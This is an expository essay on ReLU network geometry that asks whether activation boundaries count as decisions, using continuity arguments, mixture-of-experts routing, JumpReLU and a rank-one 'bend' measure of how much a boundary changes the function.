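# Do activation boundaries in ReLU networks mark discrete decisions?

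## Activation regions and the claim that their boundaries are decisions

A neural network is a function built from layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The total z is called the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. ReLU came into common use around 2010 and is still among the most popular nonlinear functions, although many language models now use smoother variants.

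Because each neuron has only two modes, a ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region it computes a single affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Two regions meet where some neuron switches modes. Several lines of research treat that switch as a decision, and the whole computation as a long series of them. Nobody disputes that the regions exist, but whether their boundaries are decisions is a harder question.

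### Two neurons in the plane

Suppose the input is a point (x₁, x₂) and the network has two neurons. Neuron A has pre-activation x₁ − x₂, neuron B has pre-activation x₁ + x₂, and the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Neuron A's pre-activation is zero along the line x₂ = x₁, and neuron B's is zero along x₂ = −x₁. The two lines cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges.

| Wedge | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
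|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | 2x₁ |
| Top | off | on | x₁ + x₂ |
| Bottom | on | off | x₁ − x₂ |
| Left | off | off | 0 |

An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and off for that input. An activation region is the set of inputs that share one pattern, and an activation boundary is the set of inputs at which some neuron's pre-activation is zero. So this network has two activation boundaries and four regions, each with its own affine function.

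The same thing happens in a network of any size. Write one hidden layer as ReLU(Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. For a given pattern, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then ReLU(Wx + b) equals D(Wx + b), which is affine in x. Doing this for every layer leaves a composition of affine functions, which is itself affine. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives each region's affine function in closed form, for any depth, from the network's parameters and the pattern. Each region is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), since every neuron's state adds one linear inequality.

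Some on/off patterns never occur. Sudjianto and colleagues start from the same two diagonals and add a second layer of four neurons. Six neurons allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns, but inputs produce only 22 of them.

Boundaries of later layers are not straight. In an example from *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020), a third neuron, C, takes the outputs of A and B and has pre-activation ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1. In the right wedge, C switches along the vertical segment x₁ = ½. In the top wedge it switches along x₁ + x₂ = 1, and in the bottom wedge along x₁ − x₂ = 1. In the left wedge its pre-activation is always −1, so it never switches. The pieces join into one continuous line with corners at (½, ½) and (½, −½), where it meets the diagonals. This line splits three of the four wedges, so the plane now has seven regions.

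Such a line, or its counterpart in more dimensions, is usually called a bent hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Körding proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) that, under mild assumptions and for almost all weights, it does bend at every such meeting. They then used the bends to recover layers of a hidden network from its outputs alone. The boundaries are therefore real features of the function and can be found by experiment.

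Crossing from one region into a neighbouring one ordinarily switches exactly one neuron on or off. A path through input space is therefore a sequence of single switches, which is why someone might call them steps in an argument. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that regions have at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of input dimensions, regardless of the network's width or depth.

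### Switching neurons, changing functions, changing answers

People often confuse three kinds of boundary, and the small network above is enough to show how they differ. Let C's output now be the output of the whole network.

Neuron A switches on the diagonal x₂ = x₁, so the diagonal is an activation boundary. Near the origin, for example at (0.1, 0.1), crossing it leaves the output constant at 0 because C is off on both sides, but crossing it at (2, 2) changes the network's function from x₁ + x₂ − 1 to 2x₁ − 1. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the whole network is one affine function, and the seven activation regions make up only four linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick complain that much of the literature treats the two notions as one, though they also prove that for typical weights most activation regions do lie in different linear regions.

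A class boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's top-scoring answer changes. Suppose the network chooses between "yes", with C's output as its score, and "no", with a fixed score of ½. Along the horizontal axis, C switches on at x₁ = ½, but the answer changes to "yes" at x₁ = ¾. No neuron switches at x₁ = ¾, so the answer changes inside an activation region, where the network is affine. It changes because C's output, which rises steadily with x₁, passes ½ there.

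It is normal for a classifier to give different answers to inputs with the same activation pattern, and even the work most committed to on/off patterns allows for this. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for conditions on the input that guarantee a given answer. When they build such a condition from a single input, they combine that input's complete activation pattern with an inequality requiring the desired class to have the top score. The inequality would be unnecessary if the pattern alone always determined the answer.

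An activation boundary can coincide with a boundary between output classes. In the small network that Gopinath and colleagues use as their running example, the weights imply that the network outputs class 1 exactly where one second-layer neuron is on, so the output changes class where that neuron switches. This depends on the example's weights and on its biases all being zero, so we can't assume the same of activation boundaries in other networks.

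### Reading the pattern as a path

The case for calling activation boundaries decisions is stronger than these examples may suggest. An activation pattern is a finite string of yes/no entries, and once it is fixed, the network computes an affine function of its input. Everything that distinguishes a ReLU network from linear regression must therefore lie in how inputs select patterns. On this view, the network's logic consists in determining which units are active, and the affine function within each region is routine arithmetic.

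Gopinath and colleagues come closest to asserting this outright. They hold that "a significant part (if not all) of the logic" of a feed-forward network lies in the on/off status of its neurons. They call a list of such statuses a decision pattern and compare it to a path constraint, which in program analysis is the list of conditions under which a program follows one route through its code. They expect different patterns to produce different behaviour, as different routes through a program do.

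Their own method is in slight tension with the strongest version of the claim. They search for minimal patterns, which constrain only the neurons needed to guarantee the output property, so the other neurons can switch without affecting the guarantee. When Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) released the method as a tool in *Prophecy*, they omitted the words "if not all" and allowed rules to use any threshold on a neuron's value. One of their rules for a digit classifier requires a value of at most 5.02. The neuron is on both just below and just above that threshold, so the rule distinguishes inputs that the neuron's on/off status does not.

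*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known statement of the path reading in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned. The paper calls activation regions polytopes and activation patterns spline codes, and it describes spline codes as "labels for pathways" through a stack of layers. Two neighbouring polytopes differ in one neuron, so their affine functions should be similar unless some weights are unusually large. The paper therefore proposes a group of nearby polytopes as the unit that carries meaning, and does not treat each boundary as meaningful by itself. Its experiments concern how densely boundaries lie between inputs, which is a property of many boundaries together.

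The most literal version of the reading turns the network into a decision tree, a model that sorts an input by a series of tests until it arrives at a leaf holding the output. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gives the construction:

1. Put the first neuron at the root and test whether its pre-activation is positive.
2. On both branches, test the next neuron of the layer, and so on to the layer's end.
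3. On each branch, use the results so far to work out the next layer's pre-activations as affine functions of the original input, and test those.
4. At each leaf, write down the affine function that remains.

The tree computes exactly the same function as the network. Its depth equals the number of hidden neurons, and each node makes what Aytekin calls "a simple yes/no decision". *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives a more efficient algorithm and rigorous proofs. It describes inputs with the same activation pattern as following "the same computational path". *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar decision structure by symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown inputs and records the conditions at each branch.

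These equivalences are exact, but I would not put much weight on them as evidence about decisions because of how the constructions work.

Aytekin fits a network with four hidden neurons to the parabola y = x², so the tree begins with 16 leaves. Many of these are impossible because, for example, an input below −1.16 must also be below 0.32. Five remain after pruning, separated at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, and the output follows a straight line on each. The tree is correct, but squaring a number doesn't require a decision at 0.11 or 0.32. The theorem also covers any activation function. For a smooth one, Aytekin treats the curve as having infinitely many linear pieces, so that every node has infinitely many branches, and grants that this "might not be a useful result". Since every network can be represented as a tree, including smooth ones, the representation cannot show that a particular network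 works by making choices.

Size is another difficulty, since a first layer of 64 neurons can in principle give the tree 2⁶⁴ branches. Far fewer correspond to actual regions of input space. Hanin and Rolnick found that networks at the start of training cut a two-dimensional slice of input space into about half the square of the number of neurons, or roughly 1,800 regions for 60 neurons, and that training changed this little. Even so, each test in the tree combines many input features, and Monke and colleagues concede that the trees may be too complex to understand. They extract scores for the importance of each feature instead.

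An ordinary decision tree also has a constant at each leaf, so its output is flat within a leaf and can jump between leaves, whereas the leaves of a network's tree hold affine functions. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that ordinary trees with tests on weighted sums of features are equivalent to functions that look up a ReLU network's activation pattern in a table and return the entry. The network's gradient, which is constant on each region, can play the same role as the pattern, but the network's normal output cannot. The outputs of Lee and Jaakkola's kind of model do depend only on the activation pattern, but it is a different model from the classifier or regressor people usually want to interpret.

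Engineers who optimise over trained networks, or verify them, use the on/off states in yet another way. Take a neuron with pre-activation a, known to lie between a negative lower bound L and a positive upper bound U, and call its output y. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, set out the standard encoding, which adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

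y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ a − L(1 − s), y ≤ Us.

The inequalities force y = a when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0, which reproduces the ReLU exactly. A mixed-integer solver, which handles whole-number and continuous unknowns together, can then search over the network. Verification tools work similarly. *Learning to Split* (2025) aims to speed up a method in which the verifier builds a tree of cases, splitting one ReLU at a time into its on and off phases until it proves the property or finds a counterexample.

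Plate and colleagues call s a binary decision variable. The term is misleading here because a decision variable in optimisation is any unknown the solver may set, so "decision" refers to the solver's search. A neuron that stays on, or off, for every input under consideration needs no such variable. Plate and colleagues also alter the network by fixing neurons that almost never change state and merging neurons with similar patterns. On a chemical-engineering design problem, this cut computing time by 40 to 50 percent and kept the solutions within 1 percent of the reference, so many of the original binary variables had added considerable computation but had little effect on the result.

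### A discrete pattern and a choice

The literature conflates a mathematical claim with an interpretive one. The mathematical claim is that the activation pattern is discrete and exactly determines the affine function. This is true and can be proved in a few lines of matrix algebra. The interpretive claim is that each switch is a choice on which the computation depends, so the result would have been materially different if the neuron had been in its other state.

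The mathematical statement does not imply that activation boundaries are decisions. The comparison with computer programs is misleading because the two sides of a branch in a program can contain unrelated instructions, such as approving a loan and refusing it, whereas the two sides of an activation boundary share every weight in the network and differ in the state of one neuron. The activation pattern also does not record how far a neuron's pre-activation is from zero. Pre-activations of 0.001 and 50 get the same entry, while 0.001 and −0.001 get opposite ones, although the next layer receives 0.001 and 0, which are nearly equal.

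## Why the output does not jump when a neuron switches

A neuron's output barely changes as its pre-activation passes zero. This is true at every activation boundary of every ReLU network, and it is the main objection to calling the boundaries decisions. The argument is correct, but it is easy to conclude too much from it.

### The two formulas agree on the boundary

A ReLU neuron outputs 0 when it is off and its pre-activation z when it is on. It switches only at z = 0, where both formulas give 0, so its output does not jump. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls the shape a hinge rather than a jump. The other components of the network are affine maps, which are also continuous. Because a composition of continuous functions is continuous, the whole network is continuous, whatever its depth or weights.

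At a boundary where a single neuron switches, the network computes some affine function g(x) on the side where the neuron is off and g(x) + s·z(x) on the side where it is on. Here z(x) is the neuron's pre-activation, and s is a constant that combines the weights between the neuron and the output. The extra term is zero on the boundary because z(x) = 0 there. The two neighbouring regions can therefore have different slopes, but they must have the same values along their shared edge.

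The function f(x) = 2x + 3 ReLU(x − 1) has one input and one neuron, which switches on at x = 1. To the left of that point f(x) = 2x, and to the right f(x) = 5x − 3. Both formulas give 2 at x = 1, so the output does not jump there.

| x | f(x) | 2x, as if the neuron had stayed off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.03 |
| 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
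| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The slope rises from 2 to 5 when the neuron switches at x = 1, but at x = 1.01 the output is only 0.03 higher than it would have been without the switch. This difference grows in proportion to the distance past the boundary and reaches 3 at x = 2, so the neuron does matter to this function. A program that returned 4 below x = 1 and 7 above it would instead jump by 3 at the boundary.

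The size of the output change is also bounded. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers (|ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b|). Only the weights can stretch distances, so each network has a finite K such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K·d. For f, K is 5. This limit holds however many boundaries the step crosses, although K may be very large in a network with large weights.

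### No exact choice over a connected set of inputs

A ReLU network cannot output exactly 0 for some inputs and exactly 1 for all the others if every two inputs are connected by a continuous path within the set of inputs. Suppose the output is 0 at an input p and 1 at an input q. The output varies continuously along a path from p to q, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals ½ somewhere on that path.

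A continuous map from a connected set (one that cannot be split into separated pieces) to a set of separate values must be constant. ReLU networks are continuous, so a network that makes an exact choice at every point of a connected input space must make the same choice everywhere. Training the network or adding neurons does not change this.

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) makes this argument about physical devices in general. It is named after the old puzzle of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. If its position after t seconds depends continuously on where it started, some range of starting positions must leave it between the bales at that time. This is true for any t, including one long enough for the ass to starve. Lamport's principle is that no device can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs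 within a bounded time. A continuous device can therefore guarantee a discrete decision or a time limit, but not both. A feed-forward network finishes after a fixed number of layers, so it cannot guarantee a discrete decision.

Lamport considers the workarounds that people usually propose, and they fail for networks too. A fallback rule such as "if undecided, choose 0" fails because determining whether the device is undecided is itself a discrete decision about a continuous input. In a network, adding neurons to detect a middling output and replace it with 0 produces a larger ReLU network, which is also continuous. Adding noise doesn't help either. Random vibration makes it hard to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but Lamport points out that it is as likely to hold a randomly placed ball up as to knock it off. In a network, the output is still a continuous function of the input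 for each fixed draw of the noise.

### How two neurons imitate a step

Although an exact step is impossible, two neurons are enough for a close imitation. Choose a small width e and let

r(x) = (1/e) ReLU(x) − (1/e) ReLU(x − e).

Below x = 0, both neurons are off and r(x) = 0. Between 0 and e, only the first is on, and r(x) = x/e. Above e, both are on and their slopes, 1/e and −1/e, cancel, so r(x) stays at 1. With e = 0.001, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.001. Zhao describes ramps like this as the ReLU counterpart of the jumps in networks built from threshold units, which output only 0 or 1.

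How well r imitates a step depends on how one measures the error. Compare r with a true step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Any continuous function must be off by at least ½ on one side of the jump, so the worst-case error never falls below ½, however small e is. The average error over the interval from 0 to 1 is only e/2, or 0.0005 in the example. Zhao also distinguishes between controlling the error at every point and controlling its average over the data. Controlling only the average allows large errors where inputs rarely fall.

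The ramp also makes it hard to count switches as decisions. Its neurons switch at x = 0 and x = e, but the output does not jump at either point. The output rises only between them, inside a single activation region where the network is affine. If anything here counts as a decision, it happens within that region, and the boundaries only mark where the region starts and ends.

Trained ReLU networks remain continuous even when the function they are fitted to jumps. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) fitted ordinary ReLU networks to one-dimensional functions with jumps. Between the training samples on either side of a jump, the fitted networks passed through every intermediate value. Following the jump more closely required a steeper gradient.

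### Routing, JumpReLU and argmax

Some components of modern models do jump. We can tell them apart from a ReLU by comparing the outputs for two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary, each at distance δ from it, as δ shrinks to zero. For f above, the outputs at 1 − δ and 1 + δ differ by 7δ, which goes to zero. At a true jump, the difference stays above some positive amount.

A mixture-of-experts layer with top-k routing contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each input. Only the k highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which the router sets every score outside the top k to minus infinity and then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The discarded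 experts get weight zero, and the remaining experts can have weights well above zero. When two experts tie at the cut-off, an arbitrarily small change in the input can replace one with the other at full weight. Shazeer and colleagues noted the "theoretically scary discontinuities" this creates, but reported that they had not yet seen them cause a problem in practice.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, give an example in which only one of two experts runs. A small change moves the softmax weights from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), so the weights after selection change from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). If the first expert returns 10 and the second −10, the layer's output falls from 5.1 to −5.1. They remove the jump by moving the cut-off to zero, which turns the router into a ReLU. An expert now starts or stops running only when its weight is near zero, so a comparable change moves the weights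 from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) and the output from 0.1 to −0.1. The difference shrinks further as the weights get closer to the boundary.

These two routers are the clearest comparison available because both select experts discretely and change which sub-network runs, yet the output jumps in only one of them. The difference comes from the weight an expert has when the router selects it. A ReLU neuron always has weight zero when it switches on, so the output does not jump.

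Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the shrinking-distance test on a trained image classifier with 32 experts, four of them active. They chose a point with a large gap at its nearest routing boundary and moved the input perpendicular to that boundary. The output difference remained as they shrank the movement towards zero. It disappeared when they gradually blended in experts whose scores were close to the cut-off, keeping the same weights.

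The jumps do not seem very useful. In a language model with 16 experts, two of them active, smoothed routing gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.35, against 35.52 for standard routing. The smoothed version used half an extra expert per input on average, which may explain part of the gain. But a model trained with smoothing and then run with ordinary top-2 routing also improved, to about 34.6. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their ReLU router slightly outperformed top-k routing, with an average accuracy of 40.03 percent against 39.67 on seven language tasks. So even where the output does jump, the jump is weak evidence that the model needs a discrete choice there.

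**JumpReLU.** Sparse autoencoders rewrite a language model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Many early ones used ReLU to determine which features are active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies a problem with this. The threshold that determines whether a ReLU unit fires is also subtracted from the input to give the output. If the threshold is 1, an input of 3 gives an output of 2, and an input of 1.01 gives 0.01.

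In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use JumpReLU, a unit that outputs 0 when its input z is below a positive threshold θ and z itself when it is above. With θ = 1, an input of 0.99 gives 0 and an input of 1.01 gives 1.01, so the output jumps by θ at the threshold. They say the benefit is that JumpReLU separates which features are active from how strongly they are active. A plain ReLU cannot separate the two, because a unit that has only just switched on always has an output near zero.

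The jump in JumpReLU makes training harder. Moving the threshold slightly usually doesn't change the output for a given input, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the threshold is usually zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an artificial derivative that is nonzero in a narrow window around the threshold. A ReLU's boundary can be trained without this substitute, because even a small shift in the bias of an active neuron changes its output.

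A classifier's last operation, the argmax, picks the class with the highest score and so turns continuous scores into a discrete answer. At a class boundary, a tiny change in the scores can switch the answer from one class to another. The theorem about connected sets does not apply to the argmax because the argmax is not continuous.

Florence and colleagues proved that this last step can turn a continuous function into one that jumps. Their models compute a continuous "energy" for each pair of input x and candidate output y, and return the y with the lowest energy. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, the energy can be the distance from the point (x, y) to the function's graph. This energy is continuous everywhere, but it is lowest at y = 0 when x is below 1, at y = 1 when x is above 1, and at both when x = 1. The construction works for any function whose graph is a closed set,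 including functions that permit several outputs for the same input.

They also found a difference when training robots to copy demonstrations. On a task that required inserting a block with a tolerance of 1 mm, policies that minimised an energy succeeded in 83.3 percent of trials, and policies that output the action directly succeeded in 6.7 percent. That task involves other difficulties besides discontinuity. In a simpler simulated task that isolates the effect better, a particle has to switch from one goal to another when it gets close to the first. With the same number of demonstrations, the energy policies reached 95 percent success in up to 16 dimensions and the direct policies in up to 8. Having to approximate a jump with a steep ramp therefore hurts performance in practice.

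A language model running with greedy decoding ends in an argmax, which always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. The two formats produced different text for 49 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

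In TinyLlama, a small model, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged. At the point of divergence, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly tied in one of the formats. For prompts that did not diverge, the median gap was about 5.9. Rounding errors built up through the model's 22 layers in both groups and did not distinguish them. TinyLlama uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, but its layers are also continuous, and small errors stayed small as they passed through. Only the argmax turned some of these errors into a different token. The model then continued from that token, so the texts drifted apart, and their lengths differed by 34 tokens on average.

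The experiment also shows the effect of computer rounding. At the finest scale, any function computed with rounded numbers changes in tiny steps, as much within activation regions as at their boundaries. The continuity proof applies to the exact function, which the computer approximates.

### What continuity leaves open

The proof applies to the network's output but not to its gradient. In the example f, the gradient is 2 at x = 0.999 and 5 at x = 1.001, and moving both points closer to x = 1 does not reduce the difference. The result of a procedure that uses gradients can therefore jump at an activation boundary even though the network's output doesn't.

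Training is such a procedure. In *Branch Geometry and Finite-Radius Sensitivity of Hard-ReLU Training*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2026) study a loss with a single parameter x, ½(x − 4)² + ½(ReLU(x) + 3)². The loss is continuous at x = 0, but its slope changes there from −4 to −1. Gradient descent moves x against the slope and in proportion to it, so each step raises x four times as much just below zero as just above it. They used a step size of 1/204 and compared two starting values about 0.003 apart. The parameter became positive at step 72 from one starting value and at step 73 from the other.

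That one extra step at the faster rate changes the final value of x by about 0.004, more than the distance between the starting values. It also determined which start did better on the separate loss that Li and colleagues used to compare the results. Relying on the derivative of the training run would have meant choosing the wrong start. The effect shrinks with the step size, and here the parameter crosses the boundary, whereas in the rest of the discussion the input does. Still, the switch made a discrete difference to the outcome of training, even though the loss is continuous.

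Nor does continuity mean that the change is slow. The ramp's slope is 1/e, and e can be as small as one likes. Depth makes steepness cheap. Take a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75:

s(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75).

Its slope is only 2. When it is applied twice, only inputs between 0.375 and 0.625 give an output strictly between 0 and 1. Each further application halves the width of this interval, so after ten applications in total it is about 0.001 wide, even though no weight is larger than 2.

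This is close to how digital electronics works, which is the best counterexample to any claim that continuous parts cannot produce discrete behaviour. Lamport himself raises the objection that his principle seems to imply that computers are impossible, since every step of a program needs discrete decisions in a fixed time. He answers that the circuits do not normally receive a continuous range of inputs. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, each stored bit lies in one of two separate voltage ranges, and the computer does not read a register while its voltage is between them. Designers have excluded the voltages in between, so the inputs do not form the connected set that the theorem needs.

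If an external device sets a signal just as the computer reads it, the circuit may produce an intermediate voltage, such as 2.5 volts, which some components treat as 0 and others as 1. Lamport reports that engineers failed to recognise this problem for years because they did not believe their binary circuits could produce a value between 0 and 1. Modern designs wait before using the result, and the probability that the circuit has still not settled on 0 or 1 falls exponentially with the waiting time. The repeated ramp behaves similarly, with the number of layers in place of the waiting time.

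ReLU networks can also copy the rest of the digital design. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes a logical AND. If both inputs are 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting an input from 1 gives NOT, and AND and NOT are enough to build any logical circuit. If the bits are noisy, passing them through s first turns everything below 0.25 into 0 and everything above 0.75 into 1. When its inputs are 0 or 1, the AND neuron is on exactly when both are 1, so it would be reasonable to call its switch a decision, but with inputs 1 and ½ it outputs ½.

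### Gaps in the data

Whether a steep ramp amounts to a choice therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the network. The function r(x), which ramps between 0 and e, has the same two switches whatever inputs it receives. If no input ever falls between 0 and e, its outputs are identical to those of a true step. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and e = 0.5, half of them fall on the slope and get intermediate values, so "choice" describes those cases poorly.

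A gap in the training data may only mean that nobody collected the intermediate cases, whereas designers of digital circuits take steps to keep voltages out of the middle range. Any ramp that starts and ends within the data gap fits the data equally well, so we may learn little about the task from exactly where the switches occur there.

A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. These sequences are separate points, so a continuous network can assign them separate answers. The impossibility result applies instead to the space of internal activations, which is connected. Researchers explore this space by moving gradually from one activation to another, and they sometimes find sharp transitions.

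Continuity can still limit which distinctions a model can make when its inputs are discrete tokens. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a related property for all transformers (the architecture behind most language models) whose encoding of token positions meets a mathematical condition called compactness. Once such a transformer has learned a sequence, sequences close enough to it collapse towards it. As a result, it cannot learn both sequences in certain pairs.

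A neuron contributes nothing at the moment it switches, so the switch has no immediate effect on the output. The same is true at the mild bend in f, at both ends of the steep ramp, in the AND neuron, and at boundaries where the network's function does not change at all. We cannot distinguish these cases just by observing that a neuron has switched, so the switch is not evidence of a decision. Distinguishing them requires another criterion, such as how much the slope changes or how far the output moves between inputs that actually occur.

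## Measuring how much one boundary changes the function

We can measure a boundary's effect by the change in slope, because the slope can jump at an activation boundary but the output cannot. This change, called the bend, is the difference between the network's gradients on the two sides of the boundary. If the network has several outputs, the bend is the change in the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of each output. Where the bend is zero, the neuron's switch leaves the function unchanged, so it isn't a decision. Most boundaries have a nonzero bend, though, and it is harder to judge whether that bend is large enough to matter.

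### Whether the function changes at all

Researchers disagree about what counts as a region, and therefore about which boundaries separate regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions in common use in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. They illustrate the differences with a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) for an input (x, y).

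| Definition | What counts as one region | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they only form a line | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but lines and points do not count | 5 |
| Convex region | A convex piece, in a division that uses as few pieces as possible | 4 |
| Open connected region | A maximal connected open set with one affine function | 3 |
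| Closed connected region | The same, with closed sets | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with one affine function, connected or not | 3 |

Stargalla and colleagues prove that the number never rises from one row to the next. The first two definitions depend on the network's neurons and the other four only on its function, so two networks that compute the same function can differ in the first two rows but not in the rest.

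In the example, five rays from the origin separate the five proper activation regions, but the function bends at only three of these rays. On the ray where x = 0 and y is negative, the neuron with pre-activation x switches, but the output is −y on both sides because the only second-layer neuron it feeds is off there. On the ray where y = 0 and x is positive, two first-layer neurons with pre-activations y and −y switch in opposite directions. Their effects cancel, so the output is again −y on both sides.

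The open connected region is the best of the six definitions for judging a single boundary. Two neighbouring activation regions lie in the same open connected region exactly when the function does not bend between them. Convex regions lack this property. The inputs with output −y fill a 225-degree wedge, which is not convex, so dividing it into convex pieces requires a cut where the function does not change. Closed connected regions can overlap. For example, the positive horizontal axis belongs to both the region with output 0 and the region with output −y, because both formulas give 0 there.

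For a network with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues give an exact test for whether the bends at a shared boundary cancel. The pre-activations of all the neurons that share the boundary can be written as multiples cᵢ·z of a single function z. If aᵢ is the weight from neuron i to the output, the bends cancel exactly when the sum of aᵢcᵢ over the neurons with positive cᵢ equals the sum over those with negative cᵢ. For −ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y), both sums are −1, and the total is −y.

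A boundary also has no effect where every neuron in some later layer is off, because that layer outputs zeros whatever the earlier neurons do. This happens near the origin in the network built from neurons A, B and C. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that for generic weights, a boundary has zero bend only if some layer is entirely off. "Generic" excludes a set of special weights that random weights fall into with probability zero.

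Hanin and Rolnick prove a similar lemma for any two activation regions, whether or not they are neighbours. If every layer has at least one active neuron in both regions, the gradients differ for almost all weights. Their proof writes the gradient as a sum over the paths from input to output whose neurons are all active, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Two regions can have equal gradients only if a certain polynomial in the weights is zero. There are finitely many such polynomials, and each vanishes only on a set of measure zero.

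The lemma does not cover every network that people use. It does not apply to the example above because many of that network's weights are exactly zero, and pruning, which deletes weights from a trained network, can produce the same situation. Still, neighbouring activation regions seem to share exactly the same linear function only rarely in practice. *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023), which presents a method for visualising ReLU networks, reports that a network's class scores usually had as many linear regions as activation regions, and suggests that a boundary erased by one neuron tends to survive in others.

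A test for exact equality will therefore discard few boundaries. But under the lemma, even gradients as close as (1, 2) and (1.000001, 2) count as different. Plate and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of trained networks in which many linear regions were locally redundant because their affine functions were similar. A useful test needs a tolerance, and choosing one requires measuring the size of the bend.

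### The bend formula

Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for generic weights, each flat piece of boundary belongs to a single neuron, so only one neuron switches near a typical boundary point. That neuron's pre-activation z(x) has a constant gradient ∇z near the point because no neuron in an earlier layer switches there. No neuron in a later layer switches there either, so each extra unit of the neuron's output changes the network's outputs by a constant vector g. For a network with one output, g is the number s that multiplied z(x) in the continuity argument.

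As before, switching the neuron on adds g·z(x) to the affine function. The Jacobian therefore changes by

J(on) − J(off) = g(∇z)ᵀ.

The entry in row k and column j is the k-th entry of g times the j-th entry of ∇z. Every row is a multiple of ∇z, so the matrix has rank one.

The change must have this form because the function is continuous. The two affine functions agree on the boundary, so only the slope perpendicular to it can change. That slope changes by the vector |∇z|·g, whose length, |g||∇z|, is the size of the bend.

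Grillo and Montúfar write |∇z|·g as a product of the network's weight matrices with the inactive neurons left out. They call it the tropical weight, after tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that studies piecewise linear functions. The positions and tropical weights of all the boundary pieces determine the network's function up to an added affine function, so they fully describe how the network differs from a linear model.

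For example, neuron A has pre-activation x₁ − x₂, whose gradient (1, −1) has length √2. At (2, 2), neuron C is on and passes A's output through with weight 1, so g = 1 and the bend is about 1.41. The functions on the two sides, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 2x₁ − 1, give the same answer, because their gradients (1, 1) and (2, 0) differ by (1, −1). At (0.1, 0.1), C is off, so g = 0 and the bend is zero. The score can therefore differ between pieces of the same neuron's boundary.

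To score a boundary between two inputs, a reader can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the output to measure. For a classifier, this should be the difference between two class scores, because a neuron that raises all scores equally changes neither the answer nor the probabilities.
2. Find the point where the line between the inputs crosses z = 0.
3. Compute ∇z by differentiating the pre-activation with respect to the input, and g by differentiating the chosen output with respect to the neuron's output. Keep every other neuron in its state at that point.
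4. Multiply |g| by |∇z| to get the bend.
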